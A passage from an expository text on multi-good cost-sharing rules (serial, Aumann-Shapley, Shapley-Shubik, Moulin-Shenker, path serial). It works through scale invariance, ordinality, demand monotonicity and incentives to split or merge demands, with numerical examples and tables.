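The correspondence also runs from cost shares to rations. Suppose each unit costs 1 up to some number s, and every further unit is free. Marginal cost is then 1 until the total reaches s and 0 afterwards, so each demander's cost share equals the quantity it holds when the total reaches s, which is its ration from a supply of s. The shares an additive rule assigns for these cost functions therefore determine the rationing method behind it. They also determine its shares for smooth cost functions, by Additivity, because smooth cost functions can be built from these simple ones. Moulin calls the correspondence a linear isomorphism, meaning a one-to-one match that preserves mixtures, so an even mixture of two rationing methods corresponds to an even mixture of the two cost sharing rules.

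When the goods differ, the rationing method determines the path, and each demander pays the marginal cost of its own good along it. Under random priority, the cost shares are computed separately for each order and then averaged. Averaging the holdings before computing the shares can give a different answer, because the marginal cost of one good depends on how much of each other good is present.

The "supply" in this setting may add metres to kilowatts. Nobody distributes this supply; it only measures how far along the path the demands have got. Mixing units matters little for proportional rationing, because half of a demand is the same quantity in any unit. But rationing by equal amounts requires a common measure, and someone has to justify counting a metre of floor and a metre of height equally.

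### One fixed ray, cut off at each demand

*Rationing a commodity along fixed paths* (Moulin, 1999) studies methods that allocate a scarce good along a path chosen independently of the demands. The demands serve only as caps, so anyone who demands less than the path would give them receives exactly their demand. The serial path is built this way, by taking the ray (t, t, ..., t), which is the same for every list of demands, and capping each person's amount at their demand.

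The diagonal points at q, so its direction generally changes when any single demand changes. In the two-good example, suppose the second demand grows from 3 to 10. The serial path still runs through (1, 1) and then straight up, but goes further, and the serial shares go from 0.5 and 2.5 to 0.5 and 9.5. The diagonal becomes steeper, so more of good 2 is present at every level of good 1, which raises the marginal cost of good 1. The Aumann-Shapley shares go from 1.5 each to 5 each, although the first demander still wants 1 unit.

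When the goods differ, demander i's serial share still does not depend on how far other demands exceed q_i. At each level t up to q_i, every demand above q_i enters the calculation as t.

The equal-speed ray is one of many possible rays, and it treats demanders equally only if their units are comparable. If a village of two hundred people shares a well with a single household, for example, the village's holding could rise two hundred times as fast as the household's. Each villager's water would then rise as fast as the household's, and the path would still not depend on the demands.

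The choice of units also affects which demand counts as larger. Suppose one firm stores pallets in a warehouse and another stores crates, each taking up three times the room of a pallet. The cost is the square of the room used, (x1 + 3x2)². With 3 pallets and 2 crates, the total cost is 81, and the serial rule charges the pallet firm 33 and the crate firm 48. If the crate firm wants 3 crates instead of 2, the pallet firm's share rises to 36. This happens even though the crate firm was already paying more, because the serial rule protects a firm only from increases in demands that already have at least as many units as its own, and 2 crates is fewer than 3 pallets.

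Koster uses a stricter standard, the serial principle, which compares demanders by what they pay. If the rule charges demander j at least as much as demander i, any further increase in j's demand must leave i's share unchanged. The additive serial rule fails, as the warehouse example shows. The Moulin-Shenker rule passes because it raises the active demanders' payments, instead of their quantities, at equal speed. Each active demand therefore grows at a speed of one divided by its current marginal cost.

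In the warehouse, a crate's marginal cost is always three times a pallet's, so the pallet firm's holding grows three times as fast as the crate firm's. When the pallet firm reaches 3 pallets, the crate firm has 1 crate and the cost is 36, which they split equally. The crate firm pays any further cost.

| Rule | 3 pallets, 2 crates | 3 pallets, 3 crates |
|---|---|---|
| Additive serial | 33 and 48 | 36 and 108 |
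| Moulin-Shenker | 18 and 63 | 18 and 126 |
| Aumann-Shapley | 27 and 54 | 36 and 108 |

For a homogeneous good, equal quantities mean equal payments, because everyone faces the same marginal cost. When the goods differ, a serial rule can keep only one of the two. Téjédo and Truchon (2001), in *Serial Cost Sharing in Multidimensional Contexts*, describe another option, a rule of Sprumont's that compares demands by what each would cost if supplied alone. It scales the larger demands down until their stand-alone costs match the smallest one, then applies the sorted formula. In the warehouse example, this also gives 18 and 63, because cost depends only on room.

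In exchange, the Moulin-Shenker rule loses Additivity. Its speeds depend on marginal costs, so its path depends on the cost function as well as on the demands. If the warehouse bill combined rent and heating, the paths for rent, heating and the total would generally differ, so the rent and heating shares might not add up to the shares of the total.

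## Changing the units of measurement

At the warehouse, the serial shares depended on whether a crate counted as one unit or as the space of three pallets. Scale invariance requires that changing the unit for one demand leave all shares unchanged. Koster's example is a good sold by weight, whose cost share should be the same whether the good is measured in kilos or tons.

Changing a good's unit changes the cost function as well as the demand. *Ordinal proportional cost sharing* (Wang and Zhu, 2002) handles this as follows. If each good i is measured in units r_i times smaller, where r1, ..., rn are positive numbers, then demand q_i becomes r_i·q_i, and a list y of quantities in the new units costs C_r(y) = C(y1/r1, ..., yn/rn). A rule is scale invariant if it always gives the same shares for the new demands and C_r as for the old demands and C.

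The Aumann-Shapley rule passes. By the chain rule, the marginal cost of good i in the new units is the old one divided by r_i, so its share is

$$r_i q_i \int_0^1 \frac{1}{r_i}\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(\alpha q)\,d\alpha \;=\; q_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(\alpha q)\,d\alpha .$$

There are r_i times as many units, each costs 1/r_i as much, and the two factors cancel. In the picture of the box, a new unit stretches one side, but the straight line between opposite corners stays straight and still joins them. The edges also stay edges, so the Shapley-Shubik rule is scale invariant too. But the serial path starts along a 45-degree line, and stretching one side of the box changes that angle.

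### The same order with a different bill

With C = x1·x2 and demands of 1 and 3, the serial shares are 0.5 and 2.5. If good 1 is measured in units ten times smaller, the demands become 10 and 3 and the cost function becomes x1·x2/10, so the total cost is still 3. The serial rule first raises both demands together to 3, at a cost of 0.9, and each demander pays 0.45. It then raises demand 1 alone from 3 to 10 at a marginal cost of 0.3, which adds 2.1 to demander 1's share. The serial shares are now 2.55 and 0.45, although both demanders want the same amounts as before.

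| Good 1 in units | Demands | Demander 1 pays | Demander 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten times larger | 0.1 and 3 | 0.05 | 2.95 |
| original | 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| three times smaller | 3 and 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| ten times smaller | 10 and 3 | 2.55 | 0.45 |
| a hundred times smaller | 100 and 3 | 2.955 | 0.045 |

The Aumann-Shapley shares are 1.5 and 1.5 in every row. The serial shares vary across the whole range because the serial path moves from one edge of the box to the other as the unit shrinks. Whoever chooses the unit for good 1 can therefore make the serial rule produce any split of the bill in which both demanders pay something.

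### When a common unit settles the matter

The serial rule gives the same cost shares when the units of all goods change by the same factor. If all the farms at the well switch from litres to gallons, every demand changes by the same factor and the path runs through the same points as before. Only the relative size of the units matters. Users of a network link who all want bandwidth, or households that all want water, have a natural common unit, so the failure of scale invariance has no practical effect for them.

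Dependence on units is a serious problem when the goods have nothing in common. Suppose one research group needs 40 kilowatts of electricity from a shared laboratory and another needs 200 hours of technicians' time. If we measure electricity in kilowatts, the first group has the smaller demand, so the serial rule protects it from growth in the other group's demand. If we measure it in watts, the first group demands 40,000 units, and the rule protects the second group instead. Nothing about the laboratory determines which demand is larger.

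### Fixing the conversion rates

The simplest way to keep serial cost shares from depending on the units is to fix conversion rates between the goods and justify them. If one unit of good 1 counts as r units of good 2, the serial path rises along the ray on which the converted quantities are equal. The rates are then part of the problem, so switching from kilowatts to watts changes the rate to match and leaves the shares the same.

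Conversion rates are easiest to defend when the goods use up a common resource. At the warehouse, a crate takes up as much room as three pallets. Measured by room, the 3 pallets and 2 crates are demands of 3 and 6, and the serial shares are 18 and 63. Market prices can also supply the rates, but they change, so the shares would drift from year to year even if the demands and costs stayed the same.

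This repair keeps Additivity and Dummy. It still protects demands that are small after conversion, but only if the rates stay fixed when the demands change. An error in a rate also changes the bills. For C = x1·x2 at demands of 1 and 3, raising r from 1 to 1.2 raises demander 1's share from 0.5 to 0.6.

### Measuring each demand as a fraction of itself

It is tempting to avoid rates altogether by measuring each demand as a fraction of its own final size. Every demand is then 1, whatever the good. With u_i for the fraction of demand i supplied so far, the cost function becomes D(u) = C(u1·q1, ..., un·qn). All demands are equal, so the serial path runs straight from (0, ..., 0) to (1, ..., 1), and the serial share of demander i is

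$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial D}{\partial u_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt \;=\; \int_0^1 q_i\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(tq)\,dt ,$$

which is the Aumann-Shapley share. The row of the table with demands of 3 and 3 is an instance of this, since units that make the demands equal always put the serial path on the diagonal.

The result is scale invariant, but it is no longer the serial rule. The unit for each good now depends on how much its demander wants, so demander 1 is no longer protected from growth in demander 2's demand. Measuring each demand as a fraction of a fixed amount, such as the plant's capacity, avoids this. That is the first repair again, with capacities as the conversion rates. The identity also matters for machine-learning models, whose developers often rescale the input features before training.

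### Equal speeds in money

The Moulin-Shenker rule removes the units because it equalises the speed of payments instead of quantities. In the notation for paths, demand i grows at the speed

$$\gamma_i'(t) = \frac{1}{\partial C/\partial q_i\,(\gamma(t))} \qquad \text{while } \gamma_i(t) < q_i .$$

If the unit of good i becomes ten times smaller, its marginal cost falls to a tenth and its speed in the new units rises tenfold, so its physical speed doesn't change. Someone without a formula for C can follow the path in rounds, raising each unmet demand in each round until it adds one more dollar to the cost.

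With C = (x1 + 2·x2)² and demands of 1 and 3, the bill is 49. The marginal cost of good 2 is always twice that of good 1, so under the Moulin-Shenker rule demand 1 grows twice as fast as demand 2. When demand 1 reaches 1, demand 2 is at 0.5, the cost is 4, and each demander pays 2. Demander 2 also pays the remaining 45, for a total of 47.

The path of the additive serial rule goes through (1, 1), where the cost is 9. Up to that point, demander 2 pays twice as much as demander 1, so demander 1 pays 3 and demander 2 pays 6. Demander 2 also pays the remaining 40, for a total of 46. Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, which follows the diagonal, demander 1 pays the integral of 14α from 0 to 1, which is 7, and demander 2 pays 42.

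If we count good 2 in half-units, the demand for it becomes 6 and the cost function becomes (x1 + x2)². The two goods then behave like one homogeneous good, for which the additive serial rule and the Moulin-Shenker rule agree.

| Rule | Good 2 in whole units | Good 2 in half-units |
|---|---|---|
| Additive serial | 3 and 46 | 2 and 47 |
| Moulin-Shenker | 2 and 47 | 2 and 47 |
| Aumann-Shapley | 7 and 42 | 7 and 42 |

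The Moulin-Shenker rule, however, does not determine a single path when C = x1·x2. Both marginal costs are zero at the start, and the two demanders pay equal amounts all the way along any ray x2 = k·x1, so every such ray meets the condition of equal payments. Koster rules out such cases by requiring every marginal cost to stay between two positive constants.

Adding small unit charges fills the gap, but the cost shares then depend on the charges. Suppose each unit of either good also costs 0.001. The two demands rise at the same rate until demand 1 is met, and demanders 1 and 2 pay 0.501 and 2.503. If the charge for good 1 is 0.003 instead, demand 2 grows three times as fast as demand 1, both are met at the same time, and each demander pays 1.503. A change of 0.002 in the total cost shifts about a third of the bill from demander 2 to demander 1. A rule that derives its path from the cost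 function can be very sensitive to parts of that function that hardly affect the total.

### What the Moulin-Shenker rule costs

The rule gives up Additivity, as separate bills for rent and heating at the warehouse can illustrate. With 3 pallets and 2 crates, the rent of 81 splits into 18 for the pallet firm and 63 for the crate firm, as before. Suppose heating costs (x1 + x2)² = 25, so that a crate costs as much to heat as a pallet. The pallet firm then pays 17 for heating and the crate firm pays 8. Over the two bills, the pallet firm pays 35 and the crate firm pays 71.

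If the landlord sends one bill for 106, the path changes. The payments are now equal when the crate firm has about 0.45 crates per pallet, so the pallet firm reaches 3 pallets when the crate firm has 1.34 crates and the cost is 68.2. The pallet firm pays half of that, 34.1, and the crate firm pays the remaining 71.9 of the bill. With separate bills, the crate firm would pay 0.9 less and the pallet firm 0.9 more. Under the additive serial rule they pay 50 and 56 either way.

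A better design can't avoid this loss, because no extension of the serial rule to several goods is both additive and scale invariant, a 1996 theorem of Kolpin's that Téjédo and Truchon report. For a rule that follows a single path, additivity means that the path may depend on the demands but not on the cost function. Any extension must give the ordinary serial shares when the goods are homogeneous, so its path must have equal speeds for every list of demands. But scale invariance requires the path for demands of 10 and 3 to be the path for 1 and 3 stretched tenfold along one axis, and the stretched path no longer has equal speeds. A theorem of Friedman and Moulin determines which other requirements an additive, scale-invariant rule can meet.

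### Koster's characterization

Koster proves that the Moulin-Shenker rule is the only rule that meets five requirements, on the class of smooth cost functions with C(0) = 0 and marginal costs between two positive constants:

- Continuity: for a given cost function, a small change in the demands changes the shares only slightly.
- Scale invariance.
- No exploitation: anyone who demands nothing pays nothing.
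- Null homogeneity: if every good has a marginal cost of 1 at zero and all n demanders want the same quantity t, each one's fraction of the cost tends to 1/n as t shrinks to zero.
- Self-consistency: take any partial supply d, no larger than q, for which the rule charges all demanders with non-zero demands the same amount. Their shares for q must equal their shares for d plus their shares in the problem that remains, where the demands are q − d and the costs are the extra costs beyond C(d).

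Null homogeneity is very weak, and Koster notes that all the well-known rules satisfy it. Self-consistency is more demanding. It allows the order to be supplied in two instalments, provided everyone pays the same for the first.

The proof builds the path from these requirements. Continuity, no exploitation and self-consistency together imply that for each level of total cost there is exactly one list of quantities at which everyone pays the same, and that these lists form a rising path. The proof then rescales the goods so that each has a marginal cost of 1 at zero. Null homogeneity implies that the rescaled quantities start increasing along the path at equal speeds, so by scale invariance the speeds in the original units are inversely proportional to the original marginal costs. By self-consistency, every later point on the path is the start of a new problem, so the same argument applies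 there and gives the equation for γ_i' above.

Koster credits Sprumont (1998), in *Ordinal cost sharing*, with a shorter characterization that does not involve units. It combines the serial principle from the previous section with the requirement that shares have partial derivatives with respect to the demands. Koster's later paper, *Cost Sharing, Differential Games, and the Moulin-Shenker Rule*, characterizes the rule by consistency and bounds on cost shares.

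### Scaling demands down along chosen paths

Téjédo and Truchon allow each demander to want several goods, such as gas in summer and gas in winter. Their path serial rule, like Sprumont's rule in the previous section, measures the size of a demand by its stand-alone cost. The analyst also has to specify, for each demander, a path along which to scale down the whole list of goods. The calculation then has three steps:

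1. Sort the demanders by stand-alone cost.
2. For each demander i, form an intermediate list in which everyone with a higher stand-alone cost is scaled back, along their own path, until that cost equals i's. The others keep their full demands.
3. Apply the sorted serial formula to the costs of these lists.

Changing the units doesn't change the stand-alone costs or the total costs, so the shares stay the same. For C = (x1 + 2·x2)² at demands of 1 and 3, the stand-alone costs are 1 and 36. Scaling the demand for good 2 back to 0.5 lowers its stand-alone cost to 1, equal to that of good 1. The two goods split the cost of 4 at demands of 1 and 0.5 equally, and good 2 covers the rest of the total cost of 49, so the shares are 2 and 47. The rule needs stand-alone costs that rise with demand, so it cannot handle C = x1·x2, where each good alone costs nothing.

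When everyone wants a single good, there is only one way to scale a demand down, and the rule reduces to Sprumont's. With several goods, the choice of path can matter a great deal. Suppose gas costs the square of the summer total plus the square of the winter total. Town A wants 1 unit in summer and none in winter, and town B wants 2 in each season, so the bill is 9 + 4 = 13. Town A's stand-alone cost is 1, so town B's demand has to be scaled down until its stand-alone cost falls from 8 to 1.

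| How town B's demand shrinks | Town B's scaled demand (summer, winter) | Town A pays | Town B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| summer gas first | 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 12.00 |
| both in proportion | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1.71 | 11.29 |
| winter gas first | 1 and 0 | 2.00 | 11.00 |

Téjédo and Truchon say the path may come from the demander, the planner or negotiation, and may reflect technical constraints or preferences. Letting demanders name their own paths invites strategic answers, since Town B would save money by claiming it would give up winter gas first.

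The rule is the only one that gives equal shares to demanders with equal stand-alone costs and satisfies a restricted serial principle. Under this principle, your share must stay the same when someone who already pays at least as much as you demands more, but only if their demand grows along their own path. Téjédo and Truchon show that the unrestricted principle conflicts with charging identical demands equally once even one demander wants two goods.

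Their counterexample has two demanders, and the cost is the cube of the total demand for good 1 plus the cube of the total demand for good 2. If the demands are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the cost is 54, so one demander, say the one who wants (2, 1), pays at most 27. The other's demand can grow to (2, 3) without changing that share. But if both want (2, 1), the cost is 72 and each pays 36, and one demand can again grow to (2, 3) without changing the other demander's share. With demands (2, 1) and (2, 3), the demander who wants (2, 1) would then have to pay both 36 and at most 27.

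The path serial rule and the Moulin-Shenker rule agree in the examples with (x1 + 2·x2)², but not in general. Suppose C = x1 + x2 + x1·x2² and both demands are 1. The path serial rule charges 1.5 each because both stand-alone costs are 1, while the Moulin-Shenker shares are about 1.26 and 1.74. Stand-alone costs leave out the interaction term x1·x2², in which good 2 is squared.

### Changes of scale that are not linear

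Scale invariance covers only units that are multiples of each other. In the cold store, the firm that needs a floor 2 metres on a side could instead ask for 4 square metres, and area is not a multiple of side length. The cost in thousands of dollars is then 3 × area × height, and both demands are 4. The floor firm and the height firm now pay 24 each under both rules. Before the change, they paid 32 and 16 under the Aumann-Shapley rule, and 16 and 32 under serial cost sharing.

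Sprumont proposes ordinality to exclude this. Let each f_i be an increasing function that maps the non-negative numbers one-to-one onto themselves. Two problems, with demands q and q′ and cost functions C and C′ in the class under study, are ordinally equivalent if some such functions satisfy q_i = f_i(q′_i) for every good and C′(y) = C(f1(y1), ..., fn(yn)). A rule is ordinal if it gives the same cost shares in ordinally equivalent problems. If each f_i can only multiply by a constant, this condition is scale invariance.

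Wang and Zhu repeat an example of Sprumont's in which two people travel to the same place from different starting points. The total cost is t1 + √t2 + t1·√t2, where t1 and t2 are their distances. At distances of 1 and 1, the Aumann-Shapley shares are 5/3 and 4/3. If t1 and t2 are travel times instead, the cost becomes t1 + t2 + t1·t2, the demands are still 1 and 1, and the shares are 3/2 each. The shares differ because the diagonal for distances is a curve in travel times, so the two calculations follow different paths.

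| Rule | Scale invariant | Ordinal | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive serial | no | no | yes |
| Aumann-Shapley | yes | no | yes |
| Shapley-Shubik | yes | yes | yes |
| Moulin-Shenker | yes | yes | no |
| Path serial | yes | yes | no |

The path serial rule is ordinal only if the scaling paths change along with the units. The Shapley-Shubik rule is ordinal because it uses only the costs of combinations in which each demand is met in full or not at all, and relabelling the quantities in between does not change those costs.

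Sprumont also defines an ordinal counterpart to the Aumann-Shapley rule for two demanders, and Wang and Zhu extend it to any number, under conditions on the first and second derivatives of the cost. The demanders pay in proportions that stay fixed along the path and are chosen so that all demands are met at the same time. The rule gives average-cost pricing for homogeneous goods and charges the two travellers 3/2 each under either measure. Like the Moulin-Shenker rule, it uses a path that depends on the cost function, and it violates Additivity.

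How desirable ordinality is depends on the goods. A square floor can be described equally well by its side length or its area. But two litres of water are clearly twice as much as one, and a rule that must give the same answer when the quantities are squared cannot use that fact.

Ordinality also leaves room for judgement. Téjédo and Truchon point out that the analyst could multiply each demander's stand-alone cost by a chosen factor before comparing the costs, with equal factors for demanders who enter the cost function symmetrically. The resulting rules are also ordinal and satisfy the other requirements that Sprumont had used to single out his stand-alone rule. For C = (x1 + 2·x2)² at demands of 1 and 3, multiplying demander 1's stand-alone cost by four changes the shares from 2 and 47 to 4.5 and 44.5. The factors act as conversion rates between the demanders, and they need to be justified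 as well.

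## Raising or splitting a demand, and the theorem that forces a choice

Demanders usually decide how much to ask for, though they seldom control the units in which a rule measures their goods. Demand monotonicity requires that a demander who asks for more never pays less, provided everyone else's demands stay the same. It applies only to costs that do not fall as demands rise. Under a rule without this property, a demander could lower its bill by ordering units it has no use for.

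The serial rule meets the requirement. Demander i pays its own marginal cost as the level t rises from 0 to q_i. At each level t in that range, its quantity is t, so its marginal cost there depends on the other demands but not on q_i. Raising q_i only extends the range over which demander i pays, and marginal costs are never negative, so its share cannot fall.

The Shapley-Shubik rule also passes. In any order of the demanders, demander i pays the cost with its demand minus the cost without it. Raising q_i never lowers the first cost and doesn't affect the second.

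### A larger order and a smaller bill

The Aumann-Shapley rule fails. Take the cost function C = q1·q2/(q1 + q2), with q2 fixed at 1. The cost never falls when a demand rises, and it doubles when both demands double. Marginal costs are therefore constant along any straight line from zero, and demander 1 pays its quantity times the marginal cost at the final point:

$$x_1 = q_1\left(\frac{q_2}{q_1+q_2}\right)^2 .$$

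| q1 | Total cost | Aumann-Shapley: demander 1 | Aumann-Shapley: demander 2 | Serial: demander 1 | Serial: demander 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

When demander 1 raises its order from 1 to 3, its price per unit falls from 1/4 to 1/16, so its bill falls by a quarter. Demander 2 still wants one unit but pays more than twice as much as before. The larger order tilts the diagonal towards good 1, and adding good 1 costs little where there is already a lot of it relative to good 2. This lowers the price of every unit demander 1 buys, including the first. On the serial path, the two demands still rise together to 1, each demander pays 1/4 for that stretch, and demander 1 pays the full cost of its two additional units.

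The failure also occurs with a smooth cost function, which Friedman's theorem on path rules assumes. The cost function here has a kink at zero, because its marginal costs are constant along each line from zero but differ from line to line. Adding 0.1 to the denominator makes the function smooth, and demander 1's Aumann-Shapley share still falls, from about 0.238 to about 0.209, when its demand rises from 1 to 3.

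The failure does need a falling marginal cost. Sun and Sundararajan report an observation by Redekop that the Aumann-Shapley rule is monotone when marginal costs rise, and add that the same holds for every scale-invariant path rule. For the Aumann-Shapley rule, differentiating the share shows why:

$$\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial q_i} = \int_0^1 \left[\frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(\alpha q) + \alpha q_i\,\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial q_i^2}(\alpha q)\right] d\alpha .$$

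The marginal cost in the brackets is never negative. The term with the second derivative is negative only where the marginal cost of good i falls as its own quantity grows. If that never happens, the share cannot fall, however the goods interact.

For a homogeneous good, raising a demand never lowers the demander's share of the cost, even with economies of scale. Demander i pays the fraction q_i/Q of the total cost, where Q is the sum of the demands, and neither the fraction nor the total falls when q_i rises. A larger demand can lower the share only when the goods differ and at least one of them has a falling marginal cost.

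### One farm posing as three

The serial rule is vulnerable to a different move, splitting a demand. Suppose that, among the three farms that want 1, 2 and 3 units from a well with c(y) = y², the largest registers as three farms that want 1 unit each. The five demands are now 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. All five rise together until the total is 5 and the cost is 25, so each farm pays 5. The farm that wants 2 units also pays the remaining 11.

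| Farm | Serial share | Per unit | Serial share after the split | Per unit | Aumann-Shapley, before and after | Per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wants 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 5 | 5.00 | 6 | 6 |
| wants 2 | 11 | 5.50 | 16 | 8.00 | 12 | 6 |
| wants 3 | 22 | 7.33 | 15 | 5.00 | 18 | 6 |

The largest farm cuts its bill from 22 to 15, and the other two pay the difference. The middle farm is now the largest demander and pays the highest price per unit. It can split its demand too, which leaves six demands of 1 unit, each charged 6. Once everyone has split completely, the serial rule gives the average-cost shares.

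Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, splitting a demand doesn't change anyone's total charge, whether or not the other goods are the same. Two orders for the same good have the same marginal cost at every point on the diagonal, so every unit of that good has the same price, whoever buys it.

With economies of scale, the serial price per unit falls with the size of the order, and demanders gain by merging instead. If the farms that want 1 and 2 units from the pipe with c(y) = √y pose as one farm that wants 3, their combined bill falls from 1.41 to 1.22, and the third farm's bill rises from 1.04 to 1.22.

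The Shapley-Shubik rule is also vulnerable to this. If the cost is y³ and the demands are 1 and 3, the larger demander pays 45. Three demanders of 1 unit each in its place would pay 48 in total, so they could save 3 by merging.

For a homogeneous good, only average-cost pricing can treat equal demands equally without giving anyone a reason to split or merge demands. Suppose that splitting and merging never change what a group pays in total, and that every demand is divided into small orders of the same size. The charge for each order is the same, so each demander pays in proportion to the number of orders it placed, which is average-cost pricing. (Demands without a common divisor need an approximation, which works if shares never fall as demands rise.) Any rule that charges small users of the well less per unit than large users therefore gives large users a reason to split.

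How much this matters depends on how hard it is to pose as several demanders. A town cannot easily register twice with a regional water authority, but a user of a computer network may be able to open a second account in a minute.

### Four requirements and three rules

None of the three rules has every property one might want, and Friedman and Moulin prove that no better additive rule is available. They consider rules that satisfy Additivity and Dummy, and four further requirements. Two of these are scale invariance and demand monotonicity. The other two concern only homogeneous goods:

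- Average-cost pricing: when all demanders want the same good, every unit has the same price.
- Upper bound: when all demanders want the same good, there is a natural cap on each cost share.

A suitable cap on demander i's share is c(n·q_i), the total cost if all n demanders asked for as much as i does. The serial share stays within this cap whenever cost does not fall as output rises, because demander i stops paying once total output reaches q^i, which is at most n·q_i. With convex costs, the serial share also stays within the tighter cap of c(n·q_i)/n from the calculations at the well.

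Four requirements make six pairs, and each pair either singles out a rule or family of rules or is impossible to satisfy.

| | Demand monotonicity | Upper bound | Average-cost pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | random-order rules | no rule | Aumann-Shapley |
| Demand monotonicity | | serial | no rule |
| Upper bound | | | no rule |

A random-order rule works like the Shapley-Shubik rule, except that the orders have fixed probabilities that need not be equal. In Sun and Sundararajan's statement of the theorem, the pair that leads to random-order rules comes with a technical condition, that cost shares change continuously when a demand is near zero. They then single out the Shapley-Shubik rule by adding Anonymity, which requires that relabelling the demanders does not change what each pays.

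Average-cost pricing violates the upper bound in the well example. When the largest farm wants 10 units, average-cost pricing charges 13 to the farm that wants 1 unit. The upper bound caps that farm's charge at 9, the total cost of supplying 1 unit to each of the three farms.

### Why only queues satisfy both scale invariance and demand monotonicity

A one-off surcharge shows why so few rules survive. Suppose two demanders owe a surcharge of 1 as soon as good 1 has reached a quantity of 3 and good 2 a quantity of 2. There is no other cost. On any path, the demander whose good reaches its threshold last pays the whole surcharge. (A steep ramp in place of the sudden charge would keep the cost function smooth.)

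Suppose demander 2 wants 4 units, so good 2 reaches its threshold halfway along the diagonal. If demander 1 also wants 4 units, good 1 reaches its threshold three quarters of the way along, and demander 1 pays 1. If demander 1 wants 8 units, good 1 reaches its threshold three eighths of the way along, so demander 2 pays instead. Demander 1 thus avoids the surcharge by doubling its order. On the serial path, good 2 reaches 2 before good 1 reaches 3, so demander 1 pays in both cases.

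The same device applies to any scale-invariant rule that is not a queue. Every rule that satisfies Additivity and Dummy is an average of paths, so demander 1's share of the surcharge is the total weight of the paths on which good 1 reaches its threshold last. Under scale invariance, this weight can depend only on the two thresholds as fractions of the demands. When demander 1 asks for more, its threshold becomes a smaller fraction of its demand, so good 1 reaches the threshold earlier on every path and the weight cannot rise. Demand monotonicity rules out a fall, so the weight does not depend on good 1's threshold. By the same argument for demander 2, it does not depend on good 2's threshold either.

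Each pair of thresholds is a point inside the box, and demander 1's share is the total weight of the paths that pass above that point. A path through the interior passes above some points and below others, so a rule that gave it any weight would give demander 1 different shares at different points. The rule can therefore put weight only on the two paths along the edges, each of which completes one demand before starting the other. The weights on these two paths are the same for all demands.

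The serial rule can give the same shares as a random-order rule for a particular set of demands. With C = x1·x2 and demands of 1 and 3, it charges 0.5 and 2.5, the same average shares as a queue in which demander 1 comes last one time in six. With demands of 2 and 3, that chance becomes one in three, so the serial rule doesn't have the fixed odds of a random-order rule. Sun and Sundararajan prove that, for cost functions built from such products, every path rule gives the same shares as a queue whose odds may vary with the quantities.

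### How the homogeneous case determines the rest

Average-cost pricing applies only when everyone wants the same good, but together with scale invariance and Additivity it fixes the shares for every smooth cost function. Take C = x1·x2 with demands of 1 and 3, and use the identity

$$(x_1+x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 + x_2^2 .$$

The left side is a homogeneous cost of 16, which average-cost pricing divides into 4 and 12. By Dummy, demander 1 pays the full x1² term, 1, and demander 2 pays the full x2² term, 9. By Additivity, each pays the remaining 3 for 2·x1·x2, and therefore 1.5 for x1·x2. This derivation gives the Aumann-Shapley shares without using a path.

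Scale invariance extends the argument to powers of weighted sums, such as (x1 + 2·x2)², because a change of units turns them into homogeneous costs. Every polynomial is a combination of such powers, and polynomials approximate any smooth cost function. *Cost sharing*, a paper on cost functions with kinks, credits Billera and Heath and, separately, Mirman and Tauman with the first purely economic justifications of Aumann-Shapley prices, in 1982. Billera and others had already applied the theory to telephone billing in 1978.

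The upper bound and demand monotonicity lead to the serial rule in a similar way. Suppose two people want the same good. The question is how much of it each holds when the total supplied is s.

1. Suppose the first s units are free and the rest cost 1 each. Someone who wants at most s/2 has a cap of c(2q_i) = 0 and pays nothing, so they must already hold everything they asked for.
2. Suppose instead that the first s units cost 1 each and the rest are free. Each person then pays exactly for what they hold at s. By demand monotonicity, asking for more never lowers this amount, so someone who wants more than s/2 holds at least s/2.
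3. If both want more than s/2, they hold s/2 each. If one wants less, that person holds their full demand and the other holds the rest.

This is rationing by equal amounts, the method behind the serial path. The argument for more people and for goods that differ takes further steps, but the cap plays the same role.

The upper bound is incompatible with scale invariance because it favours the smaller demand. Suppose demander 1 wants 1 unit and demander 2 wants 1,000 units of the same good. Demander 1 must have its unit by the time the total reaches 2, when demander 2 has a thousandth of its demand. The path therefore runs very close to the edge on which demand 1 is filled first. If the demands are swapped, the path has to run close to the opposite edge. A scale-invariant rule uses the same paths in both cases, once they are expressed as fractions of the demands, so it cannot satisfy the bound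 in both.

### When a group asks for more

Demand monotonicity covers one demander at a time. Sprumont (2010), in *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method*, characterizes the serial rule using a stronger property, group demand monotonicity, which requires that when a group of demanders all raise their demands, they cannot all pay less.

The Shapley-Shubik rule satisfies demand monotonicity but not group demand monotonicity. Suppose two exhibitors rent stands in a hall, and a caterer decides how many hours the hall stays open. The landlord charges 1 per stand per hour, but never for more than 2 stands, so the cost is C = min(x1 + x2, 2)·x3. At first, each exhibitor wants one stand and the caterer wants one hour. Then each exhibitor asks for two stands, and the bill stays at 2.

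| Rule | One stand each: each exhibitor, caterer | Two stands each: each exhibitor, caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.33, 1.33 |
| Aumann-Shapley | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.25, 1.50 |
| Serial | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.50, 1.00 |

If only one exhibitor asks for a second stand, that exhibitor pays more under the Shapley-Shubik rule, 0.67 instead of 0.50. If both exhibitors ask for one, either's demand is enough to bring the hall to its maximum charge, so an exhibitor who comes last in the order adds nothing to the cost. The caterer then pays for stands that the exhibitors asked for.

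The serial rule prevents this because the group member whose demand was smallest before the increase cannot end up with a lower bill. Until the rising level t reaches that member's original demand, everyone in the group holds exactly t under both the old and the new demands, and nobody outside the group has changed their demand. The member's charges up to that level are therefore the same as before, and any further charges are at least zero.

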